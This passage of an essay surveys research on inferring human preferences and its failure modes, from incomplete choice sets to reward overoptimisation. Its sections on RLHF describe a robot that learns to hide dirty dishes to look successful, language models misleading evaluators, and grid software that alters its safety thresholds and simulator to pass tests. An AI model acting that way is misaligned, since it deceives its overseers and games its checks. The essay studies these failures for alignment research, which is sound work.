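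This is probably the most useful of the replies in everyday cases, but its assumption is also the hardest to notice. Nobody has chosen or listed the assumptions that a language model absorbs, and people don't all share the same ones. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. A developer who asks a model what Bob wants and acts on the answer is assuming that the usual way of describing people like Bob is right about him. Where writers disagree, or few have written about a case, the answer may still sound confident, and Bob's behaviour can't be used to check it.

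### Whether there is a reward function to find

A person may not have a reward function to infer. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what people want "wasn't well defined" than to answer it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons to agree, one of which is that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences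 had gaps of this kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from more specific values. In their account, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or health, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then decides. The weighing depends on the context, so she may have no settled preference before she has to choose. A learner could try to infer the standards from her decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that decisions alone may contain too little information.

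*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that it is unclear which level a system should treat as authoritative. Bob may want a cigarette now and also want to live to see his grandchildren grow up. There may be no fact about which of these desires is his true reward function and which is a mistake.

These arguments still allow a system to learn something about a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can approximately represent someone's preferences, and an approximation is often enough. It is least reliable when a system has to trade one important value against another on a person's behalf, because that is where the person is most likely to have no definite preference.

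### What the theorem leaves untouched in narrow tasks

The theorem, like the earlier ambiguity, doesn't matter for a system that only has to predict or copy people. Even a system that has to improve on people can succeed if the task is narrow enough. Christiano accepts that in some domains people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The learner in the Google Maps study was built on the normative assumption that travellers choose their routes fairly well, which few travellers would dispute.

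Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think learning a reward function suits tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another, as they do with minutes and hills. Christiano expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. City planners need to know whether people who drive half a mile to the shops want to drive or do it out of habit, but records of their trips are consistent with either explanation.

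## When the learner knows far more than the person it observes

When the learner allowed for a false belief about the café, it had to consider only one fact that the person might not know. The differences could be larger with a highly capable system, which may know of options she has never heard of, model the world using concepts she doesn't have, and observe results she can't see. These differences can distort what it infers about her preferences, and they raise the question of whether it should act on her understanding of the world or its own.

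### Options the person never considered

A noodle-lover gets 1 from lunch at the noodle bar and 0 from lunch at the café, after subtracting the walk. Suppose a third restaurant has opened on a street she never uses. The learner thinks it equally likely that lunch there would be worth 3 to her or 0. With β at 1, the probability that she goes to the noodle bar is:

| | Third restaurant worth 3 | Third restaurant worth 0 |
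|---|---|---|
| She knows about it | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| She has never heard of it | 0.73 | 0.73 |

She has never heard of the new restaurant, so her lunches are no evidence of what it would be worth to her. But a learner that assumes she knows about it lowers the probability that it is worth 3 from 50 to 17 per cent after one visit to the noodle bar, and to 0.03 per cent after five. A robot fetching her lunch would try the new restaurant at even odds, when it is worth 1.5 on average, but would go to the noodle bar at 17 per cent, when the average falls to 0.5.

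A learner that starts out assuming a 50 per cent chance that she has never heard of the restaurant does much better. Its estimate falls to 39 per cent after one visit to the noodle bar, then rises to 43 per cent after five and towards 50 per cent with more, because repeated visits suggest that she doesn't know about the restaurant. The learner avoids a false conclusion but still has no evidence about whether she would like the restaurant. It could get some by telling her about the place, or by working out her likely reaction from other things she values, as de Font-Reaulx proposed.

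Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested how much such errors matter using simulated people who demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava. Each person gave the best demonstration on her own list of options, but the learner interpreted it using a different list. The table shows how much less reward this learner earned than one that had the person's real list, averaged over 24 runs.

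| Who has the best option | The learner's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Lacks some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both | Has all of hers and more | −0.04 |
| Both | Lacks some of hers and has others | −0.001 |
| Only the learner | Has all of hers and more | 0.23 |
| Only the learner | Lacks some of hers and has others | 2.06 |

In every row the median loss was zero, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change what the learner did. A negative loss means that the wrong list helped, which can happen by luck. In the restaurant example, a learner that wrongly assumes she rejected the new restaurant ends up closer to the truth if the restaurant is really worth 0, but further away if it is worth 3.

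The large losses in the last row occurred when the person's choice was the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, both of her routes were long and crossed a lot of lava, and she picked the slightly better one. The learner's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so the learner inferred that she preferred long routes with a lot of lava. This can't happen if the learner's list includes all of her options and at least two of them differ in value, because the list then contains something worse than her choice.

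Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a long list. That is reasonable advice for a robot that knows about as much as its user. But the more options a learner knows about, the more likely the best one is something the user has never heard of. The fourth row covers that case, and there the learner lost reward on average. They drew most of the lists at random, which they say is unrealistic, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often the options real people overlook would cause trouble. When they gave the simulated person a more realistic bias by having it consider only routes that end at the goal, the learner lost 0.67.

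The same error arises when a person knows about an option but can't take it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner that overestimates what someone can do may infer that she places a high value on not doing something she is in fact unable to do. A very capable system would be especially prone to this error if it judged people's abilities by its own. For example, a system that could design a cure for someone's illness might treat her failure to cure herself as evidence that she would rather be ill.

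### Translating between ontologies

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties that its model of the world contains. The methods in earlier sections gave the learner and the person the same ontology, since both planned with the same list of states. A surgeon in 1840 might operate without washing his hands. If the learner's states include bacteria, and it assumes that he plans with those states, it will infer that he cares little whether his patients survive. The learner could avoid this mistake by treating him as believing that washing makes no difference, but it would need a similar correction for every concept he lacks. It would also have to work out which of its own states match what he means by a patient getting better.

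*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a much simpler goal, producing diamond. Programmers with an atomic model of physics label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To use these labels, they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. The system later develops a better model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in it, so every outcome scores zero.

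The system's decisions then depend entirely on the small probability it still gives to the old physics. Suppose that probability is 0.1 per cent. One plan would make a tonne of diamond, but only if the new physics is right, and another would make a gram, but only if the old physics is right. The system chooses the second plan, although it is almost certain that plan will produce nothing.

A physicist would identify carbon atoms as those whose nuclei have six protons. Soares calls the general problem of finding such correspondences ontology identification, and credits Peter de Blanc with introducing it in 2011. The system could work out again what the labels referred to whenever its model of the world improves. Soares considers this approach promising but far from a usable method. He expects it to require a better understanding of models with several levels, since people rarely think about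 their surroundings in terms of atoms.

For a system that learns from a person, the translation could take the form of a probability. Write ω for a course of events in the learner's terms, h for one in the person's terms, and U_H for her utility function. The learner can then score ω by

U(ω) = Σ P(h | ω) U_H(h)

where P(h | ω) is the probability that h is the right description of ω in her terms. Suppose she values fresh noodles at 3 and stale ones at 0, while the learner's model contains temperatures, hours and counts of microbes. For noodles that the cook froze straight after boiling and has just reheated, the learner might put the probability that they are "fresh" at 0.6, which gives them a value of 1.8.

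That calculation makes sense if there is a fact about whether she would count them as fresh and the learner is just unsure of it. But she may never have had to decide, and her answer might depend on how someone described them. The translation also has to work for situations the system itself creates, which may be unlike anything she has experienced.

The learner could ask the person about doubtful cases, but a detailed model of the world contains an enormous number of distinctions about which her behaviour gives no evidence. Soares imagines a system that has learned from examples of happy people and asks its programmers what else matters. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether the people need to have brains. A system with a good enough model of people might be able to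 identify which question to ask first, but someone would have to design it to use that model in the right way.

John Wentworth described a closely related difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy. These are variables in a person's own model of the world, and a system meant to serve that person has to find what, if anything, they correspond to in reality. In one of Wentworth's examples, a system shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. He would much prefer the other world, but the pictures don't show the killing, so he ranks the two about equally. If the system shows him mass graves and he ranks that world lower, it may learn only that he prefers genocides to stay out of sight.

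### Whether a model of mistakes would already include the translation

Christiano has suggested that anyone who solved the easy goal inference problem would solve ontology identification along the way. The surgeon example shows why this is plausible. To infer what the surgeon wants from a complete table of his behaviour, a learner must explain why he doesn't wash his hands. A good explanation would attribute this to his understanding of disease and predict what he would do with a better one. A learner that could do this reliably would already have connected his concepts to its own.

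Solving ontology identification would help much less with goal inference. A learner could know exactly which objects Bob means by "cigarettes" and still not know whether he values smoking or is addicted. This is a good reason not to treat translation as the main obstacle to learning human values.

Still, work on translation could be useful even without inference from human behaviour, because a system with a concrete goal such as making diamonds has to locate that goal in its model of the world. The existing models of mistakes also fall well short of what the argument requires. Boltzmann rationality and hyperbolic discounting describe how a person chooses badly among states that she and the learner both recognise, but they don't cover a person who lacks the relevant concept.

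### Results the person can't see

A person can have all the right concepts and still not see what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that the evaluator's choices between two pieces of behaviour follow the Boltzmann formula, but that she judges each by its expected return given what she saw. Standard RLHF treats her judgement as if it were based on what really happened. It therefore learns how good each course of events looks to her, and trains the system to maximise that.

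For example, a robot in the kitchen has to deal with dirty dishes while the owner is out. Clean dishes in the cupboard are worth 3 to her, dirty dishes on the worktop 0, and dirty dishes in the cupboard −2. If the robot tries to wash the dishes, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them on the worktop. When she comes home, she looks only at the worktop. If it is clear, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot washed the dishes and a 20 per cent chance that it hid them, so she expects a clear worktop to be worth 2.

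| What the robot does | Real value | How good it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to wash the dishes | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Hides them in the cupboard | −2 | 2 |
| Leaves them on the worktop | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns to hide the dishes because her approval has taught it that dirty dishes in the cupboard are worth 2. It can learn this without intending to deceive her. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates its results by more.

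An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If the owner thought there was a 70 per cent chance that a clear worktop meant hidden dishes, she would value a clear worktop at −0.5, and the robot would get her best evaluation by leaving the dishes in plain view. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Leaving the dishes out makes her underestimate the robot's results less, but the results are worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

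They prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy learned by RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to her. The same holds for direct preference optimisation. The problem disappears if she knows exactly what policy the robot follows and reasons perfectly, because she would then rate a clear worktop at −2 as soon as the robot took to hiding dishes. But she would have to know the robot's policy already, and that is what she is watching it to find out.

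Lang and colleagues tested tiny simulations in which an agent installs software and can suppress its error messages. But Lang and Forré cite work from 2024 in which language models misled human evaluators into overestimating the models' performance. The evaluators had limited time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

If the learner knows how the owner interprets a clear worktop, it can avoid treating her approval as approval of hidden dishes. But it may still not be able to work out what she wants. Write w for the value of washed dishes and h for the value of hidden ones, both relative to dishes on the worktop. Her feedback gives the learner a single equation:

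0.8w + 0.2h = 2

The true values, 3 and −2, satisfy it, but so do 0 and 10, which would make hiding the dishes the best action. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, feedback determines the return up to an added constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. This set contains the changes to the return that some reward function can produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes. The ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping, which does not change the best policy in the original environment.

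More varied observations can remove the ambiguity. If the owner once opens the cupboard and finds dirty dishes, the learner can infer h from her reaction and then work out w. A change in her beliefs can help too. If she becomes more suspicious and puts the chance of hidden dishes at 50 per cent, a clear worktop looks worth 0.5 to her, and the two equations have only one solution, w = 3 and h = −2. The learner has to know what she believed both times. Lang and colleagues show that if no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

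They compared standard RLHF with a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs, on four variants of the software task. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The new version found it in three of the four, although in one of those the feedback left the answer ambiguous and they attributed the success to luck. In another example, they showed that a return function that fits the feedback perfectly can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs does.

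A person doesn't really form probabilities over everything that might have happened inside a computer. Lang and Forré therefore represent her beliefs as a short list of features, each with a number for how strongly she believes it is present. In one of their examples, she evaluates blocks of code, and the table gives her beliefs about five of them. The last column is based on the assumption that she values a security vulnerability at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 5.

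| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Block D also contains a vulnerability, but she missed it. If a learner has only her scores for blocks A to D and assumes that she noticed everything, it will infer that vulnerabilities are worth 0 to her. If it is also given her beliefs, it can recover her other three values from the same scores. But it still can't learn how she values vulnerabilities, since she never thought she saw one. A reward function that treats them as desirable fits her scores as well as one that treats them as undesirable.

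Adding block E, where she spots the vulnerability, lets the learner work out the penalty. Validity is worth 5 and she scores the block −5, so a vulnerability is worth −10. The learner gets this right even though she still misjudges block D. If it assumed that she had also noticed the vulnerability in D, her two scores would contradict each other, and a least-squares fit would put the penalty at only 5.

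Lang and Forré prove that feedback is sufficient if the features of everything the system could do are weighted sums of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed, rightly or wrongly, she was looking at. In practice, she must sometimes recognise each kind of harm that matters, though she need not catch every instance. This is much less demanding than perfect supervision, but the guarantee does not cover harms that no evaluator has ever noticed, and these may be common when the system's work is far beyond what people can follow. Correct prior knowledge of her values can make up for some missing observations.

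Nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute. They prove that a richer model of the person's beliefs can serve as one if there is a linear translation from the model's features to the person's that is correct both for what happened and for what the person believed. Nobody has to write the translation down, but the richer model must also leave no ambiguity of its own.

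One proposal is to use the internal representations of a very capable language model. One version of the model would read a full record of what the system did. A second version would imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical person or comes from an earlier stage of training. The learner would use the second version's representations to fit a reward to the evaluator's feedback, then apply that reward to the first version's representations.

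This proposal would handle translation and hidden results together. Lang and Forré had not tested it, but they cite supporting evidence that language models represent many human concepts in a roughly linear way. They call the imitation of the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. A model may give the answers a typical person would give while its internal representations still include the vulnerability the evaluator would miss.

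### Asking the system what happened

The robot's model of the world may record where the dishes are, so the owner could try asking the robot. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report such information truthfully. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed it in 2021, and Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2024. If the owner could rely on the answers, she could give feedback almost as if she had seen everything, and nobody would need to model what she believes when she sees a clear worktop.

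The difficulty is training the system to answer truthfully. Suppose the owner rewards the robot for correct answers about things she can check. The robot could get all of those right either by reporting what happened or by predicting what she would conclude from what she can see. These strategies give different answers about the cupboard, but she never opens it, so her checks can't distinguish them. Her checks also don't help if the truth involves a concept she doesn't have. The robot would then have to translate from its ontology into hers, the same problem as in the diamond example.

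Lang and Forré describe experiments in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal representations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. They add that other researchers interpret such findings differently. A method that detects lies about familiar facts might also fail on facts that no human can verify, where an evaluator would need it most.

### Which preferences a better-informed system should serve

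Suppose the noodle-lover, who has always chosen the noodle bar over the café, sends a robot for noodles. The robot knows that today's batch is contaminated and would make her ill, but she doesn't. Being ill is worth −20 to her.

| What the robot serves | What it brings | Real value to her |
|---|---|---|
| The action she would take | Noodles | −19 |
| Her goal, using her own picture of the world | Noodles, perhaps by a faster route | −19 |
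| Her goal, using the robot's predictions | Lunch from the café | 0 |

If the robot copies her, it repeats the mistake she would have made. If it plans using her beliefs about the world, it can find plans she wouldn't have found, but it judges them as she would, so it can't correct her factual errors. A powerful search of this kind may also find plans that look good to her but aren't, such as hiding the dishes. When the robot uses its own predictions, it values the noodles at 1 − 20p, where p is the probability that they are contaminated, and switches to the café once p is above 5 per cent.

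The robot's better information helps only if it understands why she wants the noodles. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may wrongly believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. A system that knows the drug is ineffective should suggest another treatment in the first case, point out the mix-up in the second, and leave them alone in the third.

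Philosophers have used the idea of informed preferences to explain what is good for a person. Peter Railton's 1986 essay *Facts and Values* proposes that someone's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. Her good therefore depends on what her informed self would want for her actual, uninformed self, which can differ from what the informed self would want for her own use. For example, an informed noodle-lover would have no use for a hygiene report on the noodle bar, but she would want her actual self to read one.

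The theory gives a clear and plausible answer for the contaminated noodles. She lacks one fact that bears directly on something she already cares about, and she would almost certainly change her order if the robot told her. The robot can check this by telling her.

The answers become much less clear when she would need to know what a different life is like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that a description can't always convey this, and that living through the alternatives one after another wouldn't work either, because each experience changes how a person responds to the next. Someone who had eaten at every great restaurant might find the noodle bar dull, but that wouldn't show that it is bad for the woman who enjoys it every week. Sobel also warned that a fully informed self might look down on a person's actual life as hopelessly limited and so judge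 poorly what is good for her.

Connie Rosati raised a further objection in 1995, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. How a person interprets a fact depends on her character and imagination, and nobody could take in everything about all her possible lives without changing greatly. The fully informed person might be so different that the actual person has no reason to accept her judgment.

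These objections have little force against correcting the robot's order, but they matter for a system that would reshape someone's life around what she would want if she knew everything the system knows. Adding only the relevant facts would still leave a very knowledgeable system with thousands to choose from. It may know that the noodle bar underpays its cook, that the café's owner once bullied her brother, and that her taste for noodles began with an advertisement. If these facts would lead her to different choices, whoever decides which of them count has partly decided what she wants. Her past lunches can't show which facts should count, because she chose them without knowing any of this.

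## What happens when a capable system optimises the inferred reward

A reward function can fit everything a person has done and still be a bad guide for a system that acts on her behalf. Her behaviour covers only the situations she gets into, given her speed, strength and imagination. A system that can do more than she can will find the highest inferred reward outside those situations, where the reward function has not been checked against her choices.

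### A cost too small to see in the data

The person from the restaurant example often carries her noodles back to the office, walking half a kilometre at between 4 and 6 kilometres an hour. Lunch is worth 3 to her, and each minute on the way lowers the value by 0.1. She also cares about the danger to other people on the pavement, which lowers the value by 0.001 times the square of the speed in kilometres an hour. The learner infers the 3 and the 0.1 correctly but has no term for danger. A delivery robot then optimises the inferred reward function.

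| Speed (km/h) | Minutes on the way | Inferred value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| 11 | 2.7 | 2.73 | 2.61 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 2.95 | −0.65 |

At every speed the person walks, the value the robot infers is within 0.04 of the real one. The inferred value keeps rising with speed, so the robot always goes as fast as it can. If its top speed is 11 km/h, it does better than she could, but at 60 km/h the result is worse for her than having no lunch.

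Adding a term for danger wouldn't be enough, because her walks contain little evidence of how much she minds it. Suppose she chooses only between 4 and 6 km/h, with β at 1. She takes the faster pace on 55.7 per cent of days, compared with 56.2 per cent if she were indifferent to danger. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would require observing about 40,000 lunches.

A few records of faster deliveries may not help either if the designer judges the learner by its average error. If one lunch in 10,000 had been delivered at 60 km/h, ignoring the danger on that trip would add less than 0.0004 to the average error, but the robot would deliver at that speed every day. A low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee low regret once a system chooses its own situations.

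### Why omitted variables go to extremes

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system optimising it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

The essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this isn't obviously true. It is likely when the system pushes its target to unusual values, as in maximising the output of a factory, but a modest target might seem safe. Suppose the robot should take exactly 6 minutes, and its penalty is the square of the difference. For a journey of random length t, the expected penalty is

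E[(t − 6)²] = variance of t + (average of t − 6)²

The robot can make the second term zero by moving at walking pace. The first term still rewards it for making the journey more predictable, which a sufficiently capable robot might do by keeping everyone else off the pavement. It would then drive the variance to an unusual value.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this pattern as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a shared constraint limits how much she can have. A robot optimises a fixed proxy that includes only some of these attributes. The paper's example is a website that recommends content, where the attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum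 of their squares can't exceed 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16, and nothing can fall below 0. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the robot moves resources to them from the other two. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach 0, while proxy utility rises throughout.

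The losses can be much larger than this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute has diminishing returns for the person, in a suitably precise sense.

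The theorem depends heavily on the shared constraint. Every attribute draws on it, so lowering any omitted attribute frees resources to raise the proxy. Most things people care about don't compete with a lunch delivery for resources, and a robot that can only walk couldn't raise the proxy by harming them. But a more capable system has more ways of converting one thing into another, so the assumption of a shared constraint becomes more realistic as capability grows. The theorem also concerns optimisation in the limit, and it doesn't show when a particular system should stop.

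An inferred reward function can also fail by including too much. People spend a lot of time on means to their ends, such as fetching cash, so a learner may reward the means themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for means can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose a robot delivers one lunch an hour for a reward of 3, an average of 0.05 a minute. If the inferred reward function also gives 0.1 for each minute spent at the cash machine, the robot does best by going there and never leaving. The person it learned from visited the machine only briefly, so this small error hardly showed in her behaviour.

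### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a system must know about someone's preferences before it can safely optimise them. They consider reward functions that depend only on outcomes, so a plan earns no reward for being ordinary. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a policy with no information could achieve. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled at random by such a policy falls over and lies there, doing nothing useful but causing no harm.

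Their main result is a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward function:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence between two probabilities, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward would score about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte. With p at one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte.

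Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be prohibitive. They imagine software that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so it still passes. The designers can patch this fault once they know about it, but they can't list all the others in advance.

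The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so a system that learns one blackout is bad cannot infer anything about the next. People's preferences are far more regular. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work, and these could change the conclusion considerably.

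### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Before using a system in a new setting, its designers might watch how it behaves in its current one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much this can reveal. Their observer sees the utility of each result, which an IRL learner usually doesn't. They also assume that the agent takes the action it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the original setting. The observer doesn't know the agent's causal model (its view of what causes what), and several models can fit the same data.

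In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure is either high or low. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have low blood pressure, and among them A always works and B works half the time. The system will now treat only patients who take a second drug that lowers their blood pressure. A looks better, but nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond once the drug had lowered theirs. In the worst case for A, it would fail for all of them and B would always work, so the overall success rates would be 40 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. In the best case for A, the reverse would happen and the rates would be 100 and 20 per cent.

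The system might therefore prefer either treatment, and more data from the original setting wouldn't settle which. If more than two thirds of patients had had low pressure, and the success rates among those patients had been the same, an observer could be certain that the system would choose A. Bellot and colleagues' general condition likewise compares the worst case for one action with the best case for another. Behaviour in one setting helps predict behaviour in another to the extent that the second setting's conditions already occurred in the first.

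### Doing better than the demonstrator

Sometimes the purpose of inferring a reward is to go beyond the demonstrations. In 2019 Brown and colleagues trained learners that outperformed their demonstrators by extrapolating from ranked demonstrations. Suppose someone ranks three of the noodle-lover's walks, putting 6 km/h first, 5 second and 4 last. A learner can fit a reward function that gives the better walks more reward, using the same formula that RLHF uses for comparisons between two answers. Optimising this function leads to speeds that nobody demonstrated. The ranking indicates the direction of improvement, which equally mediocre demonstrations would not.

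But the trend may not continue. The extrapolation helps a robot that reaches 11 km/h but not one that reaches 60 km/h, although both learned from the same correct ranking.

The learner can also pick the wrong trend. Faster walks bring hotter noodles, so a reward for visible steam would explain the ranking equally well, and a robot could optimise that reward by boiling the noodles until they fell apart. Tien and colleagues reported in 2023 that learned rewards can depend on the wrong cause. The same problem occurs in ordinary classification. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a program from Tom Dietterich's laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Someone had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the program was using the size of the air bubbles to tell them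 apart. Testing it on more slides from the same days would not have revealed the problem.

### Overoptimising learned rewards

Researchers can measure the effect of optimisation more precisely with language models. They use a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of a person's true preferences, and train a smaller proxy on its comparisons between answers. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and measure how the gold reward changes. When Gao and colleagues did this in 2023, they found that the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and then fell.

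Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on the KL divergence, they prove that in a simplified model

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ measures how much the true reward varies between answers, and p is now the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits the possible gain when there is little optimisation. With more optimisation, the data become the limit, and optimising further can't help. Doubling the possible gain then requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

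To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, had it choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. With error-free comparisons, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, and they used the proxies to select among existing answers, not to train a new policy.

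Evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems overoptimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, reaching higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones. It also cites an experiment with methods such as direct preference optimisation in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Size can help a model both learn the reward and exploit it, so the outcome depends on which ability improves faster.

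A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily safer to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of a policy trained with that model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that giving evaluators more capacity to reason doesn't necessarily make them more robust to overoptimisation.

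### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the system treats a stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Russell says in a Future of Life Institute article that what we ask for is likewise evidence of what we want, "but it's not ground truth".

Suppose the noodle-lover writes the delivery robot's reward herself, after testing the robot at speeds of up to 6 km/h. She can write a reward that favours speed, which makes the robot go at 6 km/h, or one that favours a gentle pace, which makes it go at 4. She chooses the first. The Boltzmann formula gives that choice a probability of 56.2 per cent if she doesn't care about danger and 55.7 per cent if she does. These figures are the same as for her walks because the tests covered the same speeds. A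 robot that began with even odds on whether danger matters to her would see those odds barely change. It has learned that she prefers 6 km/h to 4, but it is still, rightly, unsure whether she would want it to go at 60.

The robot's speed then depends on how cautiously it plans. Maximising the average over the two possibilities leads it to go at 14 km/h, which has a true value of 2.58 to her. If it maximises the worst case instead, it goes at about 11 km/h, which is the best speed for her. But if danger didn't matter, say because the route ran through an empty tunnel, going at that speed would be worth 0.21 less than going at 60 km/h. And if the robot also had to allow for danger ten times as great, planning for the worst case would slow it to 5.3 km/h, which is walking pace.

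Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who knows only that the robot will increase the proxy, and who wants the best guaranteed outcome. The robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits to gain a minute amount of something the proxy includes, so her best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately, which gains her nothing.

Planning for the average is less cautious, and in theory it can be immune to overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues prove this for a proxy that equals the average true reward given the data. However hard a policy optimises such a proxy, its expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. This requires the correct prior and a correct model of the comparisons. A robot whose list of possibilities doesn't include danger gives it no weight in the average, so it goes at 60 km/h.

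### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

A system can also limit how far it departs from what people already do, without knowing what might go wrong elsewhere. Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the original policy

A smaller λ keeps the system closer to the original. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information, paired with some λ, does better than any policy with no information. They call this Goldilocks' law because the right amount of capability is useful and too much is catastrophic.

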